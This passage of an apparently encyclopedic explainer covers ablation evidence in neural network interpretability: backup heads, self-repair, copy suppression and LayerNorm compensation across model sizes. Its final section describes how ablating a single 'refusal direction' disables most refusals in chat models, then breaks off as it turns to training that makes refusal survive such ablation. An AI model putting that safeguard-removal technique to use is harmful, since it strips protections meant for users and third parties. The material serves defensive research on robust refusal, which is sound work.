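# Redundancy and self-repair that defeat ablation evidence about neural network circuits

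## What an ablation measures and how a backup can hide a component

Ablation is a way to find out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher replaces the output of one part with an uninformative value, runs the network again and compares the network's output with the original. If the behaviour gets worse, the part was contributing to it. Neuroscientists reason similarly from brain lesions. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks by their internal workings, ablation and its variants are the usual evidence for a causal claim. A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on, from a single neuron to a whole layer, and a circuit is a set of components claimed to carry out a behaviour.

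If ablating a component doesn't change a network's output, the component may have had no role, or it may have been doing work that another component took over after the ablation. These two cases call for opposite conclusions about how the model works, and the output alone can't distinguish them. Language models trained in the ordinary way contain such backups, and a designer can also build them in deliberately.

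### The parts of a transformer

Most experiments on this subject use a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from those before it. At each token position a long vector, the residual stream, runs through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a model with 7 billion parameters, write the step as:

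stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and they are the only components that move information between positions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 144 heads. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

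Because the final stream is a sum, a researcher can compute how much one component's term raises or lowers a given token's logit. But later components read the same stream, so removing one term also changes their inputs and may well change their outputs.

### Ablating and patching

The simplest replacement value is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for most activations, which makes the mean over a dataset a slightly more principled choice. However, Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons lie on a circle and their mean is the centre, a point the pair never occupies. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the component's value on another input, but its results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement values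 from 15 alternative prompts and still found substantial variance from one prompt to the next.

Patching is resampling with a chosen second input. In an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The model runs on each prompt, then runs again on the corrupted prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the clean run. If the answer "Paris" returns, that component carries something important for producing it. This is a restoration test, which many papers call denoising. A removal test, or noising, puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. The usual score for either test is a logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric,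 since a removal test checks what is necessary for the behaviour and a restoration test checks what is sufficient to bring it back.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose a component C has the value c in the original run, and a researcher changes it to c′. Let Y be the output score and M all the other components, with their original values m. McGrath and colleagues take two definitions from the theory of causal inference:

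Total effect = Y(C = c′) − Y(C = c), where everything after C may respond

Direct effect = Y(C = c′, M = m) − Y(C = c), where everything else stays as it was

A negative number means the change lowered the score. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The component's own term in the final sum gives its direct effect on a logit, provided the rescaling factor is also held fixed, so there is no need to rerun the model.

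Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. This difference is the response of the later components. If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 1.0 and the logit falls by only 0.3, later components have made up the other 0.7.

Terminology varies across papers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses "total effect" only for the effect of changing the whole input from corrupted to clean, and calls the effect of patching a single component its "natural indirect effect". Before comparing numbers between papers, it helps to check which change each one refers to.

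### Two pairs that pass the same ablations

A simplified network has two components, a and b, and output y = max(a, b). On the input of interest, a = b = 1, so y = 1. Setting either component to zero leaves y at 1, but setting both to zero reduces y to 0. Each separate removal therefore has an effect of 0, while the joint removal has an effect of −1. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, so here it accounts for the whole loss. Someone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

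This network does not repair itself. Removing a does not change b, and the direct and total effects of the removal are both 0.

Suppose instead that y = a + b, where b = 0 if a = 1 and b = 1 if a = 0. In the intact network, a = 1 and b = 0, so y = 1. Removing a turns b on, which keeps y at 1, so the total effect is 0. If b is held at its original value of 0, removing a lowers y to 0, so the direct effect is −1. Here a is the primary component and b is a dormant backup. McGrath and colleagues use a toy function of the same form to illustrate self-repair.

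| | Intact | a removed | b removed | Both removed | Direct effect of removing a | Total effect of removing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum: y = max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standby: b on only if a is silent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Plain sum: y = a + b, both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first two rows agree in every column that reports an output, so removing components, singly or jointly, cannot distinguish a duplicated component from one with a standby. Telling them apart requires measuring the direct effect or, more simply, checking whether b is active in the intact run. The table includes the plain sum as a case where nothing is hidden. Two components that add their shares to a logit both show up under single ablation, however similar they are. Duplication hides a component only where something downstream levels off, as the maximum does.

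However, a gap between direct and total effect does not prove that there is a backup. McGrath and colleagues give a second toy network in which a later component subtracts whatever the first one wrote, so the output is always zero. Removing the first component has a direct effect but no total effect, even though nothing has taken over its function.

Whether an ablation makes a component look important can also depend on the replacement value. Suppose the backup in the standby pair comes on only when a falls below 0.5, and the mean of a over the dataset is 0.6. Zero ablation triggers the backup, so y does not change. Mean ablation sets a to 0.6, so the backup stays off and y falls from 1 to 0.6.

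### The same problem in the philosophy of causation

Philosophers discussed these cases long before anyone ablated a language model. David Lewis's 1973 theory starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an event e causally depends on a distinct event c if e would occur if c occurred, and would not occur if c did not. When both events happened, the first condition holds automatically and only the second needs checking. An ablation checks the second condition by removing the component and testing whether the behaviour disappears.

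Lewis held that such dependence is enough for causation but that causation can exist without it. In the standard case, two assassins aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, while B sees A pull the trigger and holds back. If A had not fired, B would have, and the dictator would still have died. The death therefore does not depend on A's action, although A plainly caused it. This is called preemption, and the standby pair has the same structure. Lewis's answer was to look for a chain of dependences. The death depends on A's bullet in mid-flight, because by then B has already held back, and the bullet depends on A. Measuring the direct effect in a network is comparable, because it involves keeping b silent, as it actually was, and then removing a. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the more general idea of considering whether the effect would depend on the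 cause if one could somehow ignore the backup process.

That remedy does not work for the maximum, which is a case of overdetermination. In such cases, several causes are each sufficient and none preempts another, as when two people throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Lewis set these cases aside because he thought we have no clear judgements about them against which to test a theory. Someone studying a network has less reason to set them aside, because a correct description of the model should include the fact that two components are each sufficient.

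Mueller brought this discussion into interpretability. He argues that the field takes the counterfactual theory for granted and so inherits its blind spot. In his example, two neurons both excite a third, whose response flattens out near its maximum. Either neuron alone brings the third close to that maximum, so removing one has little effect. The two neurons may still do different jobs, with one responding to geographical terms and the other to political terms. They will look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries, but more varied inputs could distinguish them.

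If a backup compensates perfectly, as in the standby pair, removing only the primary component doesn't change the output, so single ablations miss both components. Mueller's claim that in cases of preemption they would find the primary and miss only the backup therefore seems too strong. It holds when the backup compensates for only part of the loss, which is what researchers have usually observed in language models.

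Strict overdetermination is less well documented than preemption, and it is less clear how often it occurs. Mueller cites the success of pruning and distillation, which shrink models without much loss, as evidence that redundancy is common. But he concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect will often add up, so each can still be discovered. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical treatment, goes further and calls overdetermination "a ubiquitous feature of neural networks", equating it with redundancy. But surviving pruning shows only that a model can work without many of its parts, which is weaker than showing that two particular components each suffice for a particular behaviour.

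Mueller argues that researchers can miss a heavily backed-up component even if ablating it has a small effect. Effects in a network come in degrees, but researchers turn them into a yes-or-no result when they set a threshold and drop whatever falls below it. He adds that these omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss those kinds.

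### What a null result can mean

A component can play a part in the computation even if ablating it has a negligible effect, and two such components can't always be discarded together. In the maximum, one can discard either a or b, but not both. The most natural reading of a negligible effect is still that the component is idle on these inputs, and this is also current practice. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on combining different types of attention, explains patching with the rule that "a negligible change indicates a dispensable one". This may be good enough for someone who wants a model that uses less compute, since the model does work without the component.

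A second possibility is that the component has a duplicate. When the values are 0 or 1, the maximum is a logical OR gate, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal tests cannot completely recover such a gate. Measuring the direct effect may not reveal the duplicate, because a component that acts through a later, saturating component can have a direct effect of zero whether or not it has a duplicate.

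A dormant backup can produce a null result whether the researcher ablates the primary or the backup. A large direct effect with a small total effect gives a warning when the primary is ablated, but the intact model may contain no such warning when the backup is ablated. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, output derivative and single-ablation effect, and differ only once the primary is gone. For example, let y = max(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 0.8, and add a component n that also has the value 0.8 but that nothing reads. Slightly changing or removing either b or n leaves y at 1. Once a is removed, y falls to 0.8, and removing b as well takes it to 0, while removing n still has no effect. The proof establishes that such cases exist, but not how common they are in trained models.

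The remaining possibility is that the test could not detect the component's contribution. Patching detects only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A component that makes the model answer with some country does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. Metrics can also miss contributions. Logit difference doesn't change if a component raises both answers' logits equally, accuracy doesn't change if a contribution is too small to alter the top answer, and the log probability of the right answer hardly changes once the model is nearly certain of it.

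Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter, using restoration tests on GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main heads that write the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, they detected one of the three heads when they corrupted the prompt by swapping names, and none when they added random noise to the repeated name. With the logit difference, they detected one of the three under either corruption.

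## Measuring how far later components make up for a removal

When later components make up for part of an ablation, a researcher can identify them by comparing what each one adds to the final residual stream before and after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues did this for whole layers in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda did it for single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) broke the repair down by cause and compared models of different sizes. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined how the repair depends on the value that replaces the component.

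### The procedure

The measurement takes two runs on the same prompt:

1. Run the intact model and compute every component's direct effect on the logit of interest.
2. Ablate one component, run the model again and let everything after it respond.
3. Compute the direct effects of all later components in the second run, keeping the final rescaling factor at its value from the first run.
4. Subtract the old direct effects from the new ones and add up the differences.

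McGrath and colleagues call the result the compensatory effect. For an ablation of the attention heads in layer m, it is:

Compensatory effect = Σ (change in direct effect of attention layers m + 1 onwards) + Σ (change in direct effect of MLP layers m onwards)

The second sum starts at m because, in their model, each layer's MLP comes after its attention heads and can therefore respond to them.

The table below gives an example with invented numbers. Head A is the component under test, and the values are contributions to the logit of the correct answer.

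| | Intact run | A removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| MLP layer C | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Head D | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Everything else | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Sum, with the original rescaling factor | 4.0 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Logit, with the actual rescaling factor | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

Removing A directly lowers the logit by 2.0. The later components add back 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.3, which is the compensatory effect. The final rescaling adds another 0.1, because the stream has become slightly shorter and the model divides it by a smaller number. The logit therefore falls by 0.6, and self-repair in the sense defined earlier is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Someone who looked only at the output would estimate A's contribution at 0.6, less than a third of its direct effect.

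Of the components that responded to A's removal, only B takes over A's function. C and D lowered the answer's logit in the intact run and lower it less after the removal. The sum combines both kinds of change, so a large compensatory effect is not enough to show that the network contains a backup.

The procedure is also of little use for studying early components. Only what a component writes at the last token position can affect the next token directly, and much of what early layers do is prepare information for later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects when ablated but direct effects close to zero. If a second early component took over that preparation, summing direct effects would not identify it.

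### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They prompted it with 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, each cut off before the answer, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they used resample ablation on every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

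For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later components that depend on the missing output. In one example, the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and those in layer 20 contributed much more to the logit than in the intact run. The other attention layers hardly changed, while many of the later MLP layers subtracted less from the logit. The researchers named the rise in a later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

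They fitted a straight line across the whole dataset to predict the compensatory effect from the direct effect of the ablated layer. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how closely the compensation followed the direct effect from prompt to prompt, not the share of the damage that the network repaired. It could be just as high if the network restored a tenth of every loss. The share restored depends on the slope of the line, which was below one at every layer after the thirteenth. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

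The kind of response also changed with the depth of the ablated layer. Changes in later attention layers made up more of the response when the ablated layer was early. By layer 22 the MLP layers were the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLP layers that had stopped subtracting. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, so very little of the most regular compensation came from other attention heads taking over.

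### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a large change, and short factual prompts are an unusual kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on more general text. They tested Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, on samples of its training text, The Pile. For most of the smaller models they used a million tokens. They also tested GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. They took each replacement value from an unrelated passage of the training text. They averaged the repair for each head over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens.

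Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed repair. On average it was incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the entire loss on the next, in which case removing a head that had been helping raised the logit of the correct token. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that bore no clear relation to the effect of ablating it. Ablating single heads produced scatter like that in the earlier Chinchilla results, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the earlier scatter came from removing entire layers.

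Rushing and Nanda draw a fairly reassuring conclusion for circuit discovery. A researcher looking for a circuit needs to know whether a component matters, and the exact size of its effect is less important. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they will often stay at the top of the list even if their measured effects shrink a lot. Rushing and Nanda concede that this argument is weaker for borderline components, the ones that Mueller's objection to thresholds concerns. The argument also rests on averages over general text. They acknowledge that on a narrow task, repair may fully offset a removal, or more than offset it, and circuit research mostly uses narrow tasks.

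### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work side by side, so no component comes after the last heads and nothing is left to take over. The only step that can still respond is the final rescaling, which GPT-2 and Pythia carry out with an operation called LayerNorm. Let S be the number by which LayerNorm divides the stream in the intact run, and S′ the corresponding number after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda show that when only the rescaling responds:

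Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If S′ is smaller than S, the first term is positive for any token with a positive logit, because the model amplifies everything that remains in the residual stream. Even a small change in scale can affect the logits. For example, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 logits between two tokens by 0.2.

S′ tends to be smaller than S because it grows with the length of the stream. A head that strongly supports the correct token often writes in much the same direction as other components, so removing the head shortens the stream, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the lost length. When one last-layer head of Pythia-160M was resample-ablated on the tokens where it had its highest direct effects, S/S′ was above 1 in about 91% of cases.

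Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. This is only a rough indication, as they acknowledge. They capped the percentage for each token at 0 and 100 because a few extreme values would otherwise have dominated the average. Elsewhere they describe the number as 30% of the repair, which is a different quantity. Later estimates are lower. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that the final rescaling restored at most 0.21 logits and slightly increased the damage once they had removed more than about 140 heads. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. However, they replaced the values of only one or two neurons with values from a matching prompt, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream.

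A second source of repair is erasure by MLP layers, which works like the subtracting toy network described earlier but is only partial. If a later component subtracts 70% of what an earlier one adds to a logit, removing the earlier one lowers the logit by only 30% of its direct effect, and the other 70% is counted as repair under this procedure. In this case the ablation fairly estimates what the earlier component achieved in the intact model, and the direct effect overstates it. The small total effect can still mislead someone who wants to know which component wrote the answer into the residual stream.

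Rushing and Nanda traced some of this erasure to individual neurons in the final MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the single most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The most responsive neurons were rarely the same from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested. A list of "repair neurons" from one set of prompts would therefore probably not apply to another. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that around 40% of the neurons in the layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out.

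Attention heads can lower a logit too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, written 10.7. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers estimate that this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on a broad sample of web text. This suppression leads to repair because removing the components that predicted the word leaves the head less to suppress.

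They measured how much this matters on the name-completion task, in which GPT-2 small has to produce the name that occurs only once in the sentence. They recorded the contribution of each later component before (x) and after (y) ablating the three main heads that write the name. A component's share of the repair is its y − x divided by the sum of y − x over all later components. Head 10.7 and a second suppressing head, 11.10, together accounted for 39% of the repair. This result covers only one task in one small model.

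The same experiment also showed genuine takeovers by the circuit's backup heads, which contribute little in the intact run and start copying the name once the main heads are removed. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads and suppressing heads react to the main heads in opposite ways. When the main heads write a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less and so copy less of it. Removing the main heads reverses both reactions, and both reversals favour the correct name.

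It is less clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues tested whether they detect the prediction itself, that is, the direction in the residual stream that raises the name's logit. They removed that direction from the main heads' output before it reached the later heads. This made little difference to most of the backup heads, so they must be responding to something else in the main heads' output.

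Gupta and colleagues combined these sources into an account that adds up almost exactly. They used the same name-completion task and removed what they call retrieval heads, which look up the correct name and raise its logit. Their score is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. They subtract three kinds of repair from the direct contribution of the removed heads, and what is left is the fall in the score:

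Fall in score = contribution removed − reduced suppression − net change in all other components − change due to rescaling

When Gupta and colleagues removed the top ten retrieval heads of GPT-2 XL, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. The suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits before the removal, so weaker suppression could have restored little more. The other components became more important as more heads were removed, and from twenty heads onwards they supplied at least twice as much as the suppressing heads. Gupta and colleagues call the other components' contribution the backup response, but it is a net figure for all remaining heads and MLP layers. It therefore includes MLP layers that erase less as well as heads that take over,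 and it sets an upper limit on genuine backup only if nothing else moved in the opposite direction.

### How the replacement value changes the result

The amount of repair also depends on what replaces the component. Zero ablation tends to shorten the stream most, which increases the contribution of LayerNorm. For the last-layer head of Pythia-160M mentioned above, S was larger than S′ on about 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting it. But Rushing and Nanda note that for one head in GPT-2 small, all three methods changed the rescaling by similar amounts.

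Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. McGrath and colleagues point out that the effect of substituting the average activation need not equal the average effect of substituting individual activations. The two can differ if later components respond nonlinearly, as the threshold backup described earlier does.

Ahmad and colleagues put all three methods on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Suppose such a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the neuron's value with v then amounts to a dose of:

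λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it midway between its values on the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. For example, if the neuron is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then m = 2 and Δ = −2. Zero ablation on the true statement is then a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. If the mean over the dataset is 2, mean ablation is a dose of 0. Resampling a value of 3 from another true statement is a dose of 1, which removes nothing. Because m and Δ differ between pairs, the same method gives each pair a different dose, which the researcher cannot control.

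Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly neurons, contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them the contribution changed with the dose approximately along a straight line:

Contribution = baseline + slope × λ

In 52 cases the slope was negative, meaning that the direction contributed more to the verdict as the signal from the main neurons weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation. They think the later directions were already opposing the main neurons and the ablation reduces that opposition, so the network isn't reacting to a loss.

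The straight lines are good evidence against a backup that switches on at a threshold, at least for this task and for doses between 1 and −1. They are weaker evidence that the later directions were opposing anything in the intact model. A direction with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and its full amount at a dose of 0. That describes a dormant backup that comes on gradually, which fits the equation as well as released opposition does. Telling the two apart requires the contribution at λ = 1, where some of the directions were opposing the verdict. But the examples that Ahmad and colleagues single out did not just stop opposing the verdict; they went on to support it. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B, for instance, went from −2.1 to +3.9 over the doses tested.

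The same problem affects how Ahmad and colleagues interpret the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope, and they take this to mean that the well-known backup heads are also cases of released opposition. However, McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads did not have large negative effects in the intact run. Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects and McDougall and colleagues measured direct ones, which may explain part of the difference, but a negative slope alone does not settle the disagreement.

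A more general worry is that the response to an ablation may involve parts of the network that never operate in normal use. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network in which an intervention has this effect. The network sorts inputs into two classes, and adding the average difference between the classes to an input's activations flips the decision. On some inputs, the decision flips only because the intervention activates a unit that is inactive on every natural input. If some measured repair works this way, it shows how the network reacts to an unnatural activation and is weak evidence about its normal reserves. Grant and colleagues also showed that three common interventions move the activations of real models away from their usual distribution. They did not study the ablation of attention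 heads, so how much of the published repair works this way is an open question. One check they suggest is to look for units that the intervention turns on and natural inputs do not.

Repair also follows damage that does not silence a component completely, at least in Pythia-410M. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten of the model's retrieval heads to 4-bit numbers, a deliberately crude version of a common compression method. The heads stayed active but lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the score fell by only 0.54.

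### Larger and newer models

The results from 2023 and 2024 come from models that are now old and were mostly small. Gupta and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison across model sizes. They used six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order, and in each they zero-ablated enough retrieval heads to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

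| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, the score rose slightly after the ablation. This rise is an average over 2,000 prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda saw only occasional overshoot on single tokens. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the heads that retrieve the answer are useless or even harmful. In the three largest models, ablating these heads clearly lowered the score, but the drop was still about a third to a half smaller than their direct contribution.

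Suppression explains part of the difference. In the intact run of the 410M model, the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the score, so the score can recover a lot if they subtract less after the removal. In the 12B model they subtract about 0.2. However, Gupta and colleagues counted exactly two suppressing heads in every model, and a model with many more heads might spread suppression over more than two. Any others would be counted under "all other components", which could change the breakdown by cause but not the total repair.

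The other components also restored less in the larger models, but heads in the 12B model still responded. When Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads of that model at their original outputs, the score fell by 0.88 logits instead of 0.58. The responses therefore preserved about 0.30 logits, even though the net change in the direct effects of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. The researchers selected one responding head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. They suggest that many small changes may partly cancel in the sum, but they have not tested this. Whatever the explanation, later components can matter a good deal even when the compensatory effect is small.

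It is too early to conclude that large models don't repair themselves. Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of the loss here, but the Chinchilla model, which is about the same size, restored about 70% at its middle layers. The two experiments differ in almost everything else, including the task, the replacement value and whether they removed selected heads or a whole layer. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend with size in the OPT model family, but only on templated name-completion prompts.

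Ahmad and colleagues tested four newer models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and found directions in all of them that offset the loss of the main neurons. These models, like the others discussed here, date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 12 billion parameters. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested more recent models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they studied recovery from corrupted inputs, which they regard as related to but distinct from repair after an ablation. How strongly the largest current models compensate for a removed component is therefore unknown.

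### Why networks might learn this

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody removes components when a model is in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues remark that protection against an event that never occurs looks like a waste of parameters. Self-repair occurs even without dropout, an early suggested explanation, since DeepMind's Chinchilla model repaired itself after being trained without dropout or any method that skips layers at random. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them, which would encourage backups to develop.

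Dropout is therefore not required for self-repair. It may still strengthen repair in models that use it, and the existing comparisons can't rule this out. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while Pythia uses separate matrices, which could also explain the difference.

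McGrath and colleagues offer a conjecture they call "natural dropout". Training adjusts all the weights at once, which may occasionally break a working component. If this happens often enough, networks that can tolerate the loss of a layer will do better during training, even if the ability is of no use afterwards. McGrath and colleagues describe this as speculation and report no experiment that tests it.

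Rushing and Nanda discuss another conjecture, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the stream carries a draft of the final prediction and each layer reduces whatever error remains in it. Several heads may be able to copy a name. The first one to receive a stream that lacks the name copies it, and the later ones then do not. If a researcher removes the first head, the error is still there when the stream reaches the next head that can copy the name, and that head corrects it. Repair would then need no special mechanism, because the backup head would do the same on any input that reached it with the error uncorrected.

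There is some evidence that later heads respond to whether work has already been done. If they do, a head might also respond to its own output, so Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into the residual stream that it reads. The more they added, the less one head in GPT-2 medium contributed. They also gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the main heads normally read, and the backup heads began to copy the name. On more general text, these backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation.

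The hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, as Rushing and Nanda themselves argue. In informal observations, networks don't seem to repair some common types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token. Some circuits also depend on a fixed sequence of steps in different layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer improves the same draft. The hypothesis may therefore hold for simple operations that many heads can perform, such as copying a word, and fail for others.

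Much of the repair may be a side effect of mechanisms that exist for other reasons. LayerNorm compensates because it divides by the scale of its input. Copy suppression lowers the model's average prediction error on ordinary text, possibly by making it less overconfident, and this is enough to explain why training produces it. In the four smallest models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the score rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls, and they propose that suppression exists to correct this overshoot. In the two largest, the score reaches its maximum only at the end and suppression is weak. In saved versions of four of the models, overshoot and suppression broadly develop together during training, which is consistent with the proposal but does not prove it. These explanations do not account for heads that are nearly inactive in the intact model and take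 over a specific job after a removal.

Ordinary training can also change how much repair a component receives. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes training a model further on the name-completion task and repeatedly measuring the repair of head 9.9, one of the heads that write the name. The repair grew roughly linearly with training until its behaviour changed abruptly. This is a preliminary result for one head, but it gives a reason for caution when a developer has fine-tuned a model on the behaviour under study. Ablation results from the original model may no longer apply, because later components could now make up for more of the same head's removal.

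## Training a model to keep a behaviour when its parts are removed

Developers can also use fine-tuning to build redundancy on purpose. The clearest published examples concern refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. Developers want models to keep refusing even when someone tries to suppress refusal, so several research groups have trained models to refuse while part of the mechanism is missing.

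In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) borrow the term "fail-closed" from safety engineering. A fail-closed system denies access when one of its parts breaks, like an electronic lock that stays shut in a power cut. They argue that standard refusal training instead produces a fail-open system, in which losing one part lets harmful requests through.

### Refusal directions

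The component in these experiments is a direction in activation space. The activation at one layer and token position is a vector h, usually with thousands of entries. The simplest way to estimate a refusal direction is to average the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The dot product h · r̂ measures how much of the activation lies along the direction, and ablating the direction means subtracting that part:

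h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

For example, if h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). This is zero ablation of a single direction, and it leaves everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged. Coalson and Hong apply it at every layer and token position, which makes it stricter than ablating a head. After a head is ablated, a later head can write the same information back into the residual stream. Their method also removes anything later layers write along r̂, so refusal can survive only if the network carries it in some other way.

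The reverse intervention adds the direction r to the activations on harmless prompts. If the model then refuses them, r is sufficient to trigger refusal.

Coalson and Hong found that ablating one direction disabled most refusals in four standard chat models. Harmful compliance, the share of 200 harmful prompts that drew a response an automated classifier judged harmful, rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. Earlier studies had found several refusal-related directions in models of this kind, but the others evidently don't take over when the main one is removed. Ordinary refusal is therefore an easy case for ablation and a baseline for judging what training can change.

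### Ten rounds of ablation and retraining

Coalson and Hong's training method repeats one cycle:

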